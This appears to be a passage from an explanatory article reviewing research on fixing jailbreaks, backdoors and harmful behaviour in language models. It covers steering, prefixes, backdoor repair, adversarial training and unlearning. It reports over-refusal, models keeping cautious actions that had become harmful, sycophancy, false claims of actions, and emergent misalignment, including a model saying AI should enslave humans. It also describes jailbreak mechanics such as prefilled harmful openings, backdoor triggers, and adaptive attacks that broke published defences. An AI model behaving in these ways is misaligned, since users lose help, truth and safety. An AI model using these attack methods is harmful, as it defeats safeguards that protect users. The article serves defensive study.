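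The test favoured the methods by giving them much more data than a developer with one reported jailbreak would have. Canesse and colleagues fitted each selective method once per model, rather than once per failure, using up to 1,500 harmful prompts. They tuned its settings on separate prompts of the same kinds as those in the test. Nobody tried to get around the steering, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks.

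The ranking of the methods also changed with the model. On Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights, AlphaSteer had the highest correction score (79.7%) and the lowest preservation score (74.8%). Unconditional steering, the most damaging method on the small models, preserved 94.5% of the harmless neighbours on Scout but corrected only 62.5% of the harmful prompts. When the researchers had a different language model write the neighbours, most scores for the four smaller models changed by less than five points, but the preservation score of conditional steering fell by about ten on both Llama and Gemma. A difference of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

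### A patch in front of the prompt

The prefix learned by Arif and colleagues is easier to distribute than an edit or a steering method. It consists of 50 artificial words, each a list of numbers that corresponds to no real word. The developer trains only these numbers and keeps the model's weights fixed. The training aims first to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to make those answers more probable than the original model's own. For a model with 7 billion weights, the prefix takes up 4.71 megabytes, while the model itself takes up about 13 gigabytes.

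Three models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests before the patch and to none after it. With an ordinary written instruction to answer safely instead of the patch, they still gave unsafe answers to 28–57%. Three standard kinds of jailbreak succeeded every time against the unpatched models and never against the patched ones.

There is reason to be careful with these zeros, because a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. Arif and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a language model. For all three models, the patched version's perplexity equals that of its safer reference model to four decimal places. Two models that wrote their own answers would be very unlikely to match so exactly, so both probably gave the same stock refusals. Refusing is a good response to 320 harmful requests, but the researchers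 did not test these patched models on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

They did measure general ability for a separate prefix that discourages toxic language. It lowered the MMLU scores of two Llama models by less than one point. On a third model, Aya-23, the prefix cut the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 88% to under 2%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 49.4% to 44.0%. Aya's score on the computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%, although the prefix had nothing to do with computers.

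The prefix against harmful answers passes the test on the reported failure and stops several other forms of attack, but nobody has tested whether it also blocks harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One of the jailbreak methods adapted its wording to the model's replies, with a limit of five attempts, but none used knowledge of the prefix. This kind of patch leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only suppress a behaviour rather than remove it.

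A developer will also need more than one patch, and patches can weaken one another, which strains the comparison with software. Arif and colleagues trained a prefix on Llama 2 against toxic language, which reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 100% to 43%. They then trained the same prefix against gender bias, mixing in some of the earlier examples to preserve the first fix, and the toxic share rose to 58%. After a third round, on harmful requests, it reached 85%. Placing three separate prefixes one after another gave 93%, and averaging them gave 99%, almost the same as no patch. These figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion that patches for several risks can simply be joined together.

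### Repairing a planted fault

The most successful patch in the recent literature targets backdoors, an unusual kind of failure in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour through a model's training data. The model refuses harmful requests unless they contain a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) aims to repair such a model from a single reported failure, without knowing the trigger or seeing the poisoned data.

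Their method first looks for the trigger in the reported prompt. For each word or piece of a word, it calculates

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

where eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the bad answer. A large S means that a small change to that word would have a large effect on how probable the answer is. The method sorts the words into a high group and a low group and treats the high group as the trigger. In the main tests, 81–91% of the words it selected really did belong to the trigger.

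The second step inserts the suspected trigger at random points in 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, both with the trigger and without it. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = failure to refuse + drift on harmful requests + drift on harmless requests

The two drift terms measure how much the repair changed the model's next-word probabilities. The first covers harmful requests without the trigger, and the second covers harmless ones.

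The 20 test cases on a Llama model combined five kinds of backdoor with four ordinary tasks. The trigger worked in 91–99% of requests containing it before the repair and in at most 5% afterwards. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks, such as classifying news stories, fell by at most five percentage points.

Gao and colleagues also left out parts of the method to see what each contributed. When they trained the model to refuse harmful requests but never showed it the trigger, 88–96% of the attacks still worked, so general refusal training had not removed the hidden behaviour. When they included the trigger but dropped both drift terms, the attacks failed almost as reliably as with the full method, but the model's accuracy at classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable fell from about 95% to 49%, no better than chance. A narrow repair therefore required knowing what had caused the failure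 and having a sample of the behaviour to keep.

The same recent experiments also tested two other kinds of patch, ROME and a learned prefix. With ROME, the attacks still succeeded 91–97% of the time. With the learned prefix, they succeeded at least 90% of the time in 17 of the 20 cases. Neither method's designers had backdoors in mind. ROME ties its change to a particular subject, whereas this kind of trigger works with a harmful request on any subject.

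Patcher does well on several of the five tests. It stops the reported failure, and it still works when the attacker moves the trigger, breaks it up with stray symbols or uses a described situation instead of a fixed phrase. Attackers who knew the method and adapted their backdoors to it succeeded at most 2% of the time, though a backdoor with two separate triggers took two rounds of repair.

The evidence is weaker for harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. In most of the experiments the trigger was "Current year: 2026", which many harmless prompts also contain. During the repair, the trigger appears only in requests the model has to refuse, so the model might learn to refuse whenever the phrase appears. Measuring accuracy on news stories and film reviews would not reveal this. Gao and colleagues also do not report testing whether the backdoor returns after further training, so their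 results don't show whether the repair removed it or suppressed it.

A planted backdoor is also easier to repair than an ordinary jailbreak, because it has a single trigger, which appears in the reported prompt. If a model answers a dangerous question because the question was set inside a long and plausible story, there may be no particular phrase that caused it to answer.

### Restoring a lost refusal

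The effect of a small correction depends on what has gone wrong in the model. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that no longer refused harmful requests. In one version of each model, a direct edit had suppressed the refusal direction. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own answers, had altered a second version, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, had altered a third. All of them scored close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

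To attempt a repair, the researchers ran the original model on the same prompt and measured the strength along its refusal direction. They then moved the damaged model's strength towards that value:

h′ = h + λ(s₀ − s)r

Here s₀ is the strength in the original model, s is the strength in the damaged one, and r is the refusal direction. With λ = 1, the correction restores the original strength exactly and changes nothing at right angles to r. Kabir and Tiganj tried various layers and values of λ and reported the best result for each model.

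The correction strongly repaired the models with a suppressed refusal direction, partly repaired those altered by reinforcement learning and had essentially no effect on the fine-tuned ones. The models with the weakest refusal signal were the easiest to repair because little else in them had changed, so restoring the signal was enough. Fine-tuning seems to have changed both how models detect harmful requests and how they respond to the refusal signal.

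This is a diagnosis more than a practical repair, because it requires running a healthy copy of the model alongside, and a developer who has a healthy copy could use that instead. It does show that two models can fail equally badly on the same prompts and still need quite different fixes, so a developer can't tell from the answers alone which fix a model needs.

Kabir and Tiganj support their reading with a second experiment, in which they added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The average harmfulness of the models altered by reinforcement learning fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama, while the fine-tuned models showed "negligible sensitivity" to the instruction. They conclude that the models altered by reinforcement learning still recognise harmful requests but no longer act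 on that recognition, whereas the fine-tuned models have lost it.

Their figures support this for Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1 after fine-tuning. But Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5 after fine-tuning, slightly more than it did after reinforcement learning. That drop is not negligible, so only one model family supports the claimed contrast.

The Llama result has two possible explanations. The fine-tuned model may have kept more of its ability to recognise harm than the researchers allow, although it did much worse than the original when they asked it directly whether harmful requests broke the rules. Or it may have been too badly damaged to give a harmful answer once the prompt became more complicated. Its score on a set of school arithmetic problems had dropped from 76.9% to 2.4%, and it no longer solved any problems in a programming test. A muddled answer can score low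 for harmfulness without being a refusal, so it is impossible to tell from the harmfulness scores alone which explanation is right.

Kabir and Tiganj also did not repeat the training, so their comparison doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. They warn that the two kinds of training were not closely matched, so the wider damage in the fine-tuned models may partly reflect how strongly the training changed them rather than the kind of training.

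The same study contains one of the better examples of a behaviour changing largely on its own. Reinforcement learning had made the models so compliant that they claimed to have done things they had no means of doing, and described nonexistent things as if they were real. The researchers then briefly trained them on 16 prompts, rewarding them for admitting that they could not do something. On a test about nonexistent things, the Llama model's acceptance of false premises fell from 97% to 2%. Its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%, and its general ability changed little. The Qwen model improved much less, from 99% to 79%, and remained above the original Qwen model's rate of 61%.

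Even the Llama result needs a check for effects on related behaviours. The original Llama accepted 16% of the false premises, and the retrained model accepted fewer. The retrained model may simply have become better at spotting inventions, but it may also have started to deny the existence of real things that it had rarely seen in training. The test could not detect this because it included only nonexistent things.

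## Does training on a known jailbreak fix the weakness behind it?

To edit or steer a model, a developer has to decide where inside it to make the correction, whereas retraining needs only examples of the right answer, such as the theatre's 200 conversations. Some developers train a separate classifier instead, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. Retraining on a reported failure typically takes five steps.

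1. Collect the failure. The developer saves the prompt, the harmful answer and any standing instructions the model had at the time.
2. Generate variants. Another language model rewrites the request in other words, languages and formats.
3. Pair each variant with a refusal.
4. Mix in ordinary data, such as harmless requests with the answers the model already gives, so that it does not learn to refuse everything.
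5. Train the model on the mixture and test it again.

Training then reduces a loss of roughly this form, averaged over the examples:

loss = α × [−ln *p*(refusal | harmful request)] + (1 − α) × [−ln *p*(usual answer | harmless request)]

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of example. A refusal with a probability of 1% contributes a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of 99% contributes 0.01. Once the model refuses every variant, further training changes it very little. The loss is equally low whether the model refuses because it recognises the danger or because all the variants happen to begin with a long story.

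Extra refusal training can therefore work very well on one form of request and less well on another. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Both were completely safe on harmful requests stated outright, but less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. They also refused 41% and 36% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, while the original model refused 1.6%.

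### Searching for the worst variant

Adversarial training makes the search for variants part of the training itself. Before each change to the weights, a program looks for the version of the prompt on which the model does worst, and the model then trains on that version. The goal is

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where θ stands for the weights, *x* for a harmful prompt, *y* for the refusal the developer wants and δ for a change to the prompt. Δ is the set of changes the program may try, *L* is the loss, and E is the average over the training prompts. The inner search plays the attacker and the outer one the developer.

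The inner search can never cover every possible prompt because there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 pieces. One standard search method makes 256,000 queries to find a single string of that length, according to figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The worst prompt it finds shows only that the model can do at least that badly, so a low loss may mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Each update also changes the weights, and therefore the worst prompt. Finally, Δ contains only the kinds of change the developer thought of.

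Even a perfect inner search would miss some attacks, because it starts from a limited collection of prompts. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this is why models that resist elaborate attack strings still fail on simple rewordings and translations. To address this, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so can start from a harmful answer and write prompts that might naturally have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harm, kept the 16 most effective and searched for the worst case around each.

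The choice of variants mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the model on one effective generated prompt per type of harm, the strongest test attack still succeeded 54% of the time. With 16 prompts, it succeeded 22% of the time. But when they used the 16 least effective prompts instead, it succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective one. A developer who trains on hundreds of weak rewordings of a reported jailbreak may therefore gain very little.

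Hu and colleagues also prove that the average worst-case loss on real prompts differs from the loss on generated ones by at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is an upper bound on the loss and ε measures how far the generated prompts depart from the real ones. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and measuring ε would require a representative sample of the prompts attackers will write. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang and Birrell, 2026) addresses a different part of the problem by giving more weight to the examples that are hardest for the model. This lowered attack success substantially with little overhead, but reweighting can't add kinds of prompts that are missing from the data.

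### Do different jailbreaks have a common cause?

How much a fix for one jailbreak helps against others depends on whether jailbreaks that look different work the same way inside the model. Two studies of model activations appear to reach opposite conclusions about this.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested seven open chat models with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they recorded the activations at the end of a request with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences over 282 pairs. This average is a direction that summarises what that type of jailbreak does to the model. They then subtracted the direction from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks, including those of other types.

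In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, a correction computed from one type left on average 0–14% of the successful jailbreaks working, depending on the type and the model. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left 57–71% working. Part of what the jailbreaks share is that they make a request look less harmful to the model. When the researchers took the direction for harmfulness out of their corrections, most of the corrections became much weaker:

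| Model | Jailbreaks still working after correction (%) | After correction without the harmfulness part (%) | After a random change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

MPT is the exception, so its jailbreaks must have something else in common. The corrections also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by up to 16 percentage points, which makes its near-perfect result less impressive.

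In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. They gathered 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. For five open models, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The simplest probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts success if the sum is high enough. On new attempts using methods included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

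The researchers then left one jailbreak method out of the probe's training and tested the probe on it. Average accuracy for the simplest probe fell to 41% for Qwen2.5, 47% for Gemma, 62% and 64% for two Llama models, and 79% for Ministral, which had little safety training. In an earlier version, Kirch, Field and Casper reported a drop from 93% to 64% on Gemma, using test sets on which guessing would score 50%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, although they accept that there may be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

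The two findings are compatible. Suppose that one jailbreak shifts the activations by ***c*** + ***a*** and another by ***c*** + ***b***, where ***c*** is a shared part that weakens refusal, ***a*** and ***b*** are peculiar to each jailbreak, and all three have the same length and are at right angles. The cosine similarity of the two shifts is then 0.5, close to the averages of 0.49–0.66 that Ball and colleagues measured. Subtracting the first shift from the second gives

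(***c*** + ***b***) − (***c*** + ***a***) = ***b*** − ***a***

The shared part is gone, so the correction works on a jailbreak it was not computed from. But a probe trained on only the first jailbreak can do equally well by reading ***a*** or ***c***, and if it has learned to read ***a***, it will miss the second jailbreak. Even a probe that reads the right direction can fail if its cut-off is wrong for a new jailbreak method.

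On this account, a fix that acts on ***c*** would also work against jailbreaks nobody has reported yet. Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak weaken the same refusal direction, which suggests that such a ***c*** exists. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that takes images as well as text, where a direction computed from one category of harm helped to block jailbreaks in four others. But retraining resembles the probe more than the correction. If all the examples come from one jailbreak, learning to recognise ***a*** reduces the loss as much as restoring what ***c*** took away.

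### The first words of a reply

A well-documented shortcut of this kind is shallow alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use this term for their finding that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply.

The probability of a whole harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

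*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(first token | *x*) × *p*(rest of *h* | *x*, first token)

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe. Anything that makes the reply start with that token raises the probability to 0.9.

Qi and colleagues tested how much a reply's opening words matter in base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2% when its reply began with an apology and the start of a refusal. For Gemma, the figure fell from 85% to 1%. Safety training can thus prevent most harmful answers by teaching a model only a few opening words. But a harmful opening can also undo this training. The safety-trained Llama 2 model normally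 almost never answered these requests, but it continued 57% of the time when its reply began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

Their repair is one of the clearest published examples of retraining aimed at the cause of a weakness. They paired each of 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came at the start of the reply, and in the other half it followed the first 1–100 tokens of the harmful answer. No human writer would begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal like this, which is probably why ordinary safety training doesn't include such examples. Ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, made up 80% of the weight in the loss. The table gives the success rates of three kinds of attack, with the last two each tested on two sets of requests.

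| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer already begun, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful answer already begun, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5 and 65.6 | 18.4 and 19.0 |
| Changed settings for picking words at random | 54.9 and 84.3 | 11.3 and 1.0 |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples of one kind made two other kinds of attack succeed less often, even though neither was in the training data. That is a much larger effect than the theatre's conversations had. But all three attacks depend on getting the model past the start of its reply, which is the weakness the retraining addressed, and nobody redesigned the attacks to get around the new training.

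Later work suggests that the problem persists and extends beyond a reply's opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before replying, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallowness to language models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. A model that has begun to refuse will usually go on refusing, so training changes little later in the reply. The paper also reports weaknesses that appear even after a refusal has begun.

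### When the safe choice becomes harmful

A model can also learn to favour actions that are usually safe, even when they stop being safe. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice dilemmas, each in two versions. The second version adds a fact that makes the normally safe choice harmful. In one example, waiting for a colleague before stopping an unfamiliar process on a file server is sensible until the monitor shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files.

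When models made the safe choice in the first version of a dilemma, they repeated it in the second 32.4% of the time on average. On comparable pairs of ordinary common-sense questions, they repeated an outdated answer 15.1% of the time. Rates on the dilemmas ranged from 16% for Qwen3-32B to 78% for the small Llama 3.1 model. Ignorance of the consequences does not explain most of these errors, since in 271 of 320 cases from three models, the model correctly predicted the harm when the researchers asked directly.

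Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable caution, because an attacker could invent an emergency. When seven of the models were told that the new fact was unverified, their average rate rose from 25% to 44%. Choi and Kwon did not compare models before and after safety training, so the results do not show that safety training caused the problem. The results do give developers a reason to include training cases where the cautious action is wrong, because a training set in which refusing or waiting is always right can teach a model to refuse or wait regardless of the consequences.

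### Training against internal changes

Because searching through text is so slow, some researchers let the simulated attacker change the model's activations directly. In latent adversarial training, the attacker adds a change δ of limited size to the activations part of the way through the network:

attacker: choose δ to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), harmful answer)

developer: choose the weights to minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), refusal)

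Here *f* is the part of the model before the change and *g* is the part after it. Activations vary continuously, so the program can calculate which small change would help the attacker most instead of trying one string after another. The method also does not require guessing the wording of future jailbreaks, as long as those jailbreaks produce internal changes similar to the ones in training.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues added internal attacks to refusal training, changing the activations in four layers at once. Across six kinds of test, including plain harmful requests, the success rate against Llama 3 8B was 9–49% before this training, 0–14% after ordinary refusal training, and 0–7% with the internal attacks added. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The method took nine times as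 much computation as plain refusal training, compared with 6,558 times for an earlier method that searched for attacks in text. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, and they cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training strengthened a hidden backdoor.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a training method meant to stop a model from properly continuing a harmful answer it has started. The method pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from those of the original model, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to the original's. In principle this should work against any jailbreak, since every successful one has to produce harmful text.

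Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported breaking the protection in every case by altering the numbers that represent the prompt's words inside the model. A person typing into a chat window cannot do this, so the result mattered mainly for open-weight models, but it showed that the model could still produce the harmful answers.

### Attackers who know the defence

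Nasr and colleagues then showed that ordinary text was enough to break defences. They tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which tuned general search methods to each defence and used a lot of computation. In the original evaluations, attack success was close to zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and on every request in the test against circuit breakers.

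Two other defences that relied on training were meant to stop prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page diverts a model from its user's task. One failed in every case. The other had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but it let through 96% of the new ones. The remaining nine defences used instructions, filters or secret checks, and did little better. Knowing the defence helped most clearly against one of the secret checks, where the success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attack took account of how the check worked. Human attackers also defeated every defence covered by a contest with more than 500 participants.

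Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of training to its use of fixed or weak attacks, which a model can learn to resist without resisting others. Based on experience with image recognition, they expect adversarial training to give real protection only if it searches for new attacks throughout, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. They did not measure how much harder the defences made attacks. A defence that can always be broken with days of computation may still stop most people, which is the benefit Vassilev claims for constant patching.

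In a February 2026 comparison, Hu and colleagues tested methods that search during training. They attacked versions of Llama 3 8B with four older attack methods and with diffusion-model prompts that read more like ordinary requests. The last column gives the score on XSTest, which measures willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Best of four older attacks (%) | Diffusion prompts (%) | Harmful requests that any attack unlocked (%) | XSTest (%) |
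|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| Latent adversarial training | 15 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit breakers | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| Mixed text and internal attacks | 4 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

Latent adversarial training blocked most of the older attacks but very few of the diffusion prompts. The new method did far better, but its training prompts also came from a diffusion model, so the hardest test used the kind of prompt it was trained on. Nobody has reported an attack designed specifically against it. The three methods that trained against attacks also made the model refuse noticeably more harmless questions. The circuit breakers' score is hard to compare because their training used XSTest, the same test that measures these refusals.

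The same unevenness appears in models that companies have released. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against ten models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never worked and one worked 94% of the time. Against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the average was 9% and half of the attacks never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect if safety training teaches a model to recognise many particular kinds of attack and leaves gaps between them.

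### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a small set of examples can fail to stop a closely related jailbreak and still change seemingly unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selection of questions unrelated to programming. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, so the model must have learned something more general about the sort of assistant that would write it unasked.

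OpenAI's researchers reported later that year that a few hundred good examples reversed the effect. This is encouraging for anyone repairing such a model, but the small number of examples also suggests that the original training had suppressed the model's good behaviour without removing it. The repair may likewise have only suppressed the bad behaviour.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a public model in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad decisions. The company blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward had weakened the one that limited flattery. The tests OpenAI used to decide on the release did not measure flattery, though some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

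OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, and within days it restored the previous version. A rollback undoes everything the update did to the weights, including side effects nobody has noticed, but it also loses any improvements. OpenAI could do this because it still had a version without the fault. Most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that earlier versions of a model also have, so a developer who learns of one usually has no version without the weakness to restore.

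## How can one tell whether a behaviour was removed or only suppressed?

A developer with no clean version to restore has to repair the faulty model and then find out whether the repair removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. Better answers don't show which happened. The clearest demonstration of this comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model, to write less abuse.

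### Toxic components that stayed in place

The output of an MLP is a sum of contributions from its units:

MLP(***x***) = *m*₁***v***₁ + *m*₂***v***₂ + … + *m*ₙ***v***ₙ, where *m*ᵢ = *f*(***k***ᵢ · ***x***)

Here ***x*** is the list of activations that reaches the layer. Each unit has a key ***k*** and a value ***v***, both lists of weights. The product ***k*** · ***x*** is large when the activations resemble the key, and it determines how strongly the unit responds. The function *f* turns negative products into numbers close to zero. The unit then adds its value to the model's running total.

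Lee and colleagues looked for the units behind abusive text by training a probe on about half a million online comments. The probe could tell toxic comments from others 94% of the time. They then picked the units whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Some of these units made swearwords more likely, and others promoted words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical".

Next they gave the model preference training, which uses pairs of texts and makes the better one in each pair more probable. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the keys and values of the toxic units had hardly changed. Instead, small changes to many other units had shifted the activations away from the toxic keys. If ***k*** · ***x*** was 2 on some prompt and the shift lowers it by 2.5, the product is now −0.5 and the unit stays inactive, although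 the unit itself is the same.

Lee and colleagues checked this explanation by making seven of the toxic units respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model wrote as fluently as before.

They suspect that the bypass comes from a term in preference training that penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Developers include the term to protect the model's other abilities. If they are right, suppression is the natural result of any training designed to correct one behaviour and leave the rest alone, because bypassing a component usually changes the model's other behaviour less than removing it.

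### What a pass or a fail shows

A tester can look for a suppressed behaviour by changing the context, examining the model's activations, or training the model a little further. A fix passes if the tester doesn't find the behaviour.

| Test | What a fail shows | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the context | The model can still produce the behaviour, so the fix only suppressed it | The behaviour is gone, or nobody has tried the right cue |
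| Read the activations | The model still represents the subject, though it may not be able or inclined to act on it | This probe found nothing on these inputs |
| Train a little further | If the behaviour returns much faster than an untouched model would learn it, the fix suppressed it | Removal is more likely, but another kind of training might still bring the behaviour back |

A tester can go further than rewording a request by moving it into a setting the repair may not have covered, such as programming or a multi-step task that uses software tools.

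A test that still finds the targeted knowledge in a model's activations is harder to interpret. A model that refuses questions about nerve agents has to recognise them, so a probe will probably find nerve agents in its activations however good the fix is. A test that finds nothing is not conclusive either, because the knowledge can be stored in weights that the tested inputs don't activate. Many evaluations do not look inside the model at all. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 ways to make models forget, criticises methods that change the weights for relying on question-and-answer tests to detect remaining knowledge. Methods that intervene only while the model runs may hide an answer but leave the model's representation of it intact.

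For knowledge, removal has an exact definition, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state as

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, *U* for the procedure meant to remove the knowledge, and *Y* for the correct answer to a question. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about the answer from the resulting weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had really lost this fact should have the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate *I* directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test.

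### A relearning test in numbers

To test whether a model still holds facts that were supposedly removed, Deeb and Roger divide the facts into two sets, retrain the model on one and test it on the other. Retraining the model on all the facts and measuring how quickly it learns them would also teach it the facts again, making it hard to tell old knowledge from new. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some of them does not help the model guess the rest.

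Suppose the theatre's model has memorised the birth years of 500 subscribers, and the developer has trained it to forget them. The developer sets 100 subscribers aside and retrains the model on the correct years for the other 400. For comparison, the developer gives the same retraining to the model as it was before the fix and to a model that had never seen any of the birth years. All three models then answer 100 four-option questions about the subscribers who were set aside.

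| Model | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 90 | 92 |
| After the fix | 27 | 81 |
| Never saw the birth years | 25 | 26 |

Before retraining, the repaired model does little better than guessing, and the fix looks like a success. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate compares the scores afterwards:

recovery rate = 81 ÷ 92 = 88%

The retraining contained nothing about these 100 people, so the repaired model must have kept most of what it knew about them. But the recovery rate overstates how much it kept, because the model that never saw the birth years would have a rate of 26 ÷ 92 = 28% from guessing. Subtracting that model's score from both numbers gives (81 − 26) ÷ (92 − 26) = 83%. If the repaired model had scored 30 instead of 81, the difference from 26 could easily have been chance, and the developer would have some reason to think the knowledge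 was gone.

A skill such as programming is harder to test this way, because practising one part of it improves the others. The tester has to judge by how quickly the skill returns. A slow return is only weak evidence of removal, since some methods are designed to make retraining difficult without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested one of these methods and recovered the knowledge by trying a wider range of training settings.

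### How much unlearned knowledge came back

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They became popular as an alternative to refusal training because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. In 2024, two studies found that the leading methods mostly hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and then retrained it on 628 of the targeted facts. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Strengthening the unlearning until it badly damaged the model's other knowledge often made little difference to recovery. To check that the test could detect suppression, they also built a model in which facts were suppressed but not removed. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 35% to 83% after retraining.

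The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on these, not far above chance. Knowledge added late may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so that a refusal could not conceal knowledge. The original model answered 64.4% correctly. The table shows the results of training the repaired models on ten examples that did not contain the hazardous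 knowledge, and of reading their activations without retraining. RMU disrupts a model's activations on the unwanted subject, and NPO makes the unwanted answers less probable.

| Method | Accuracy after the fix (%) | Best reading from the activations (%) | After ten further examples (%) | Share of the lost accuracy regained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 61.6 | 92 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 52.7 | 66 |
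| Refusal training | 27.9 | 48.2 | 57.0 | 80 |

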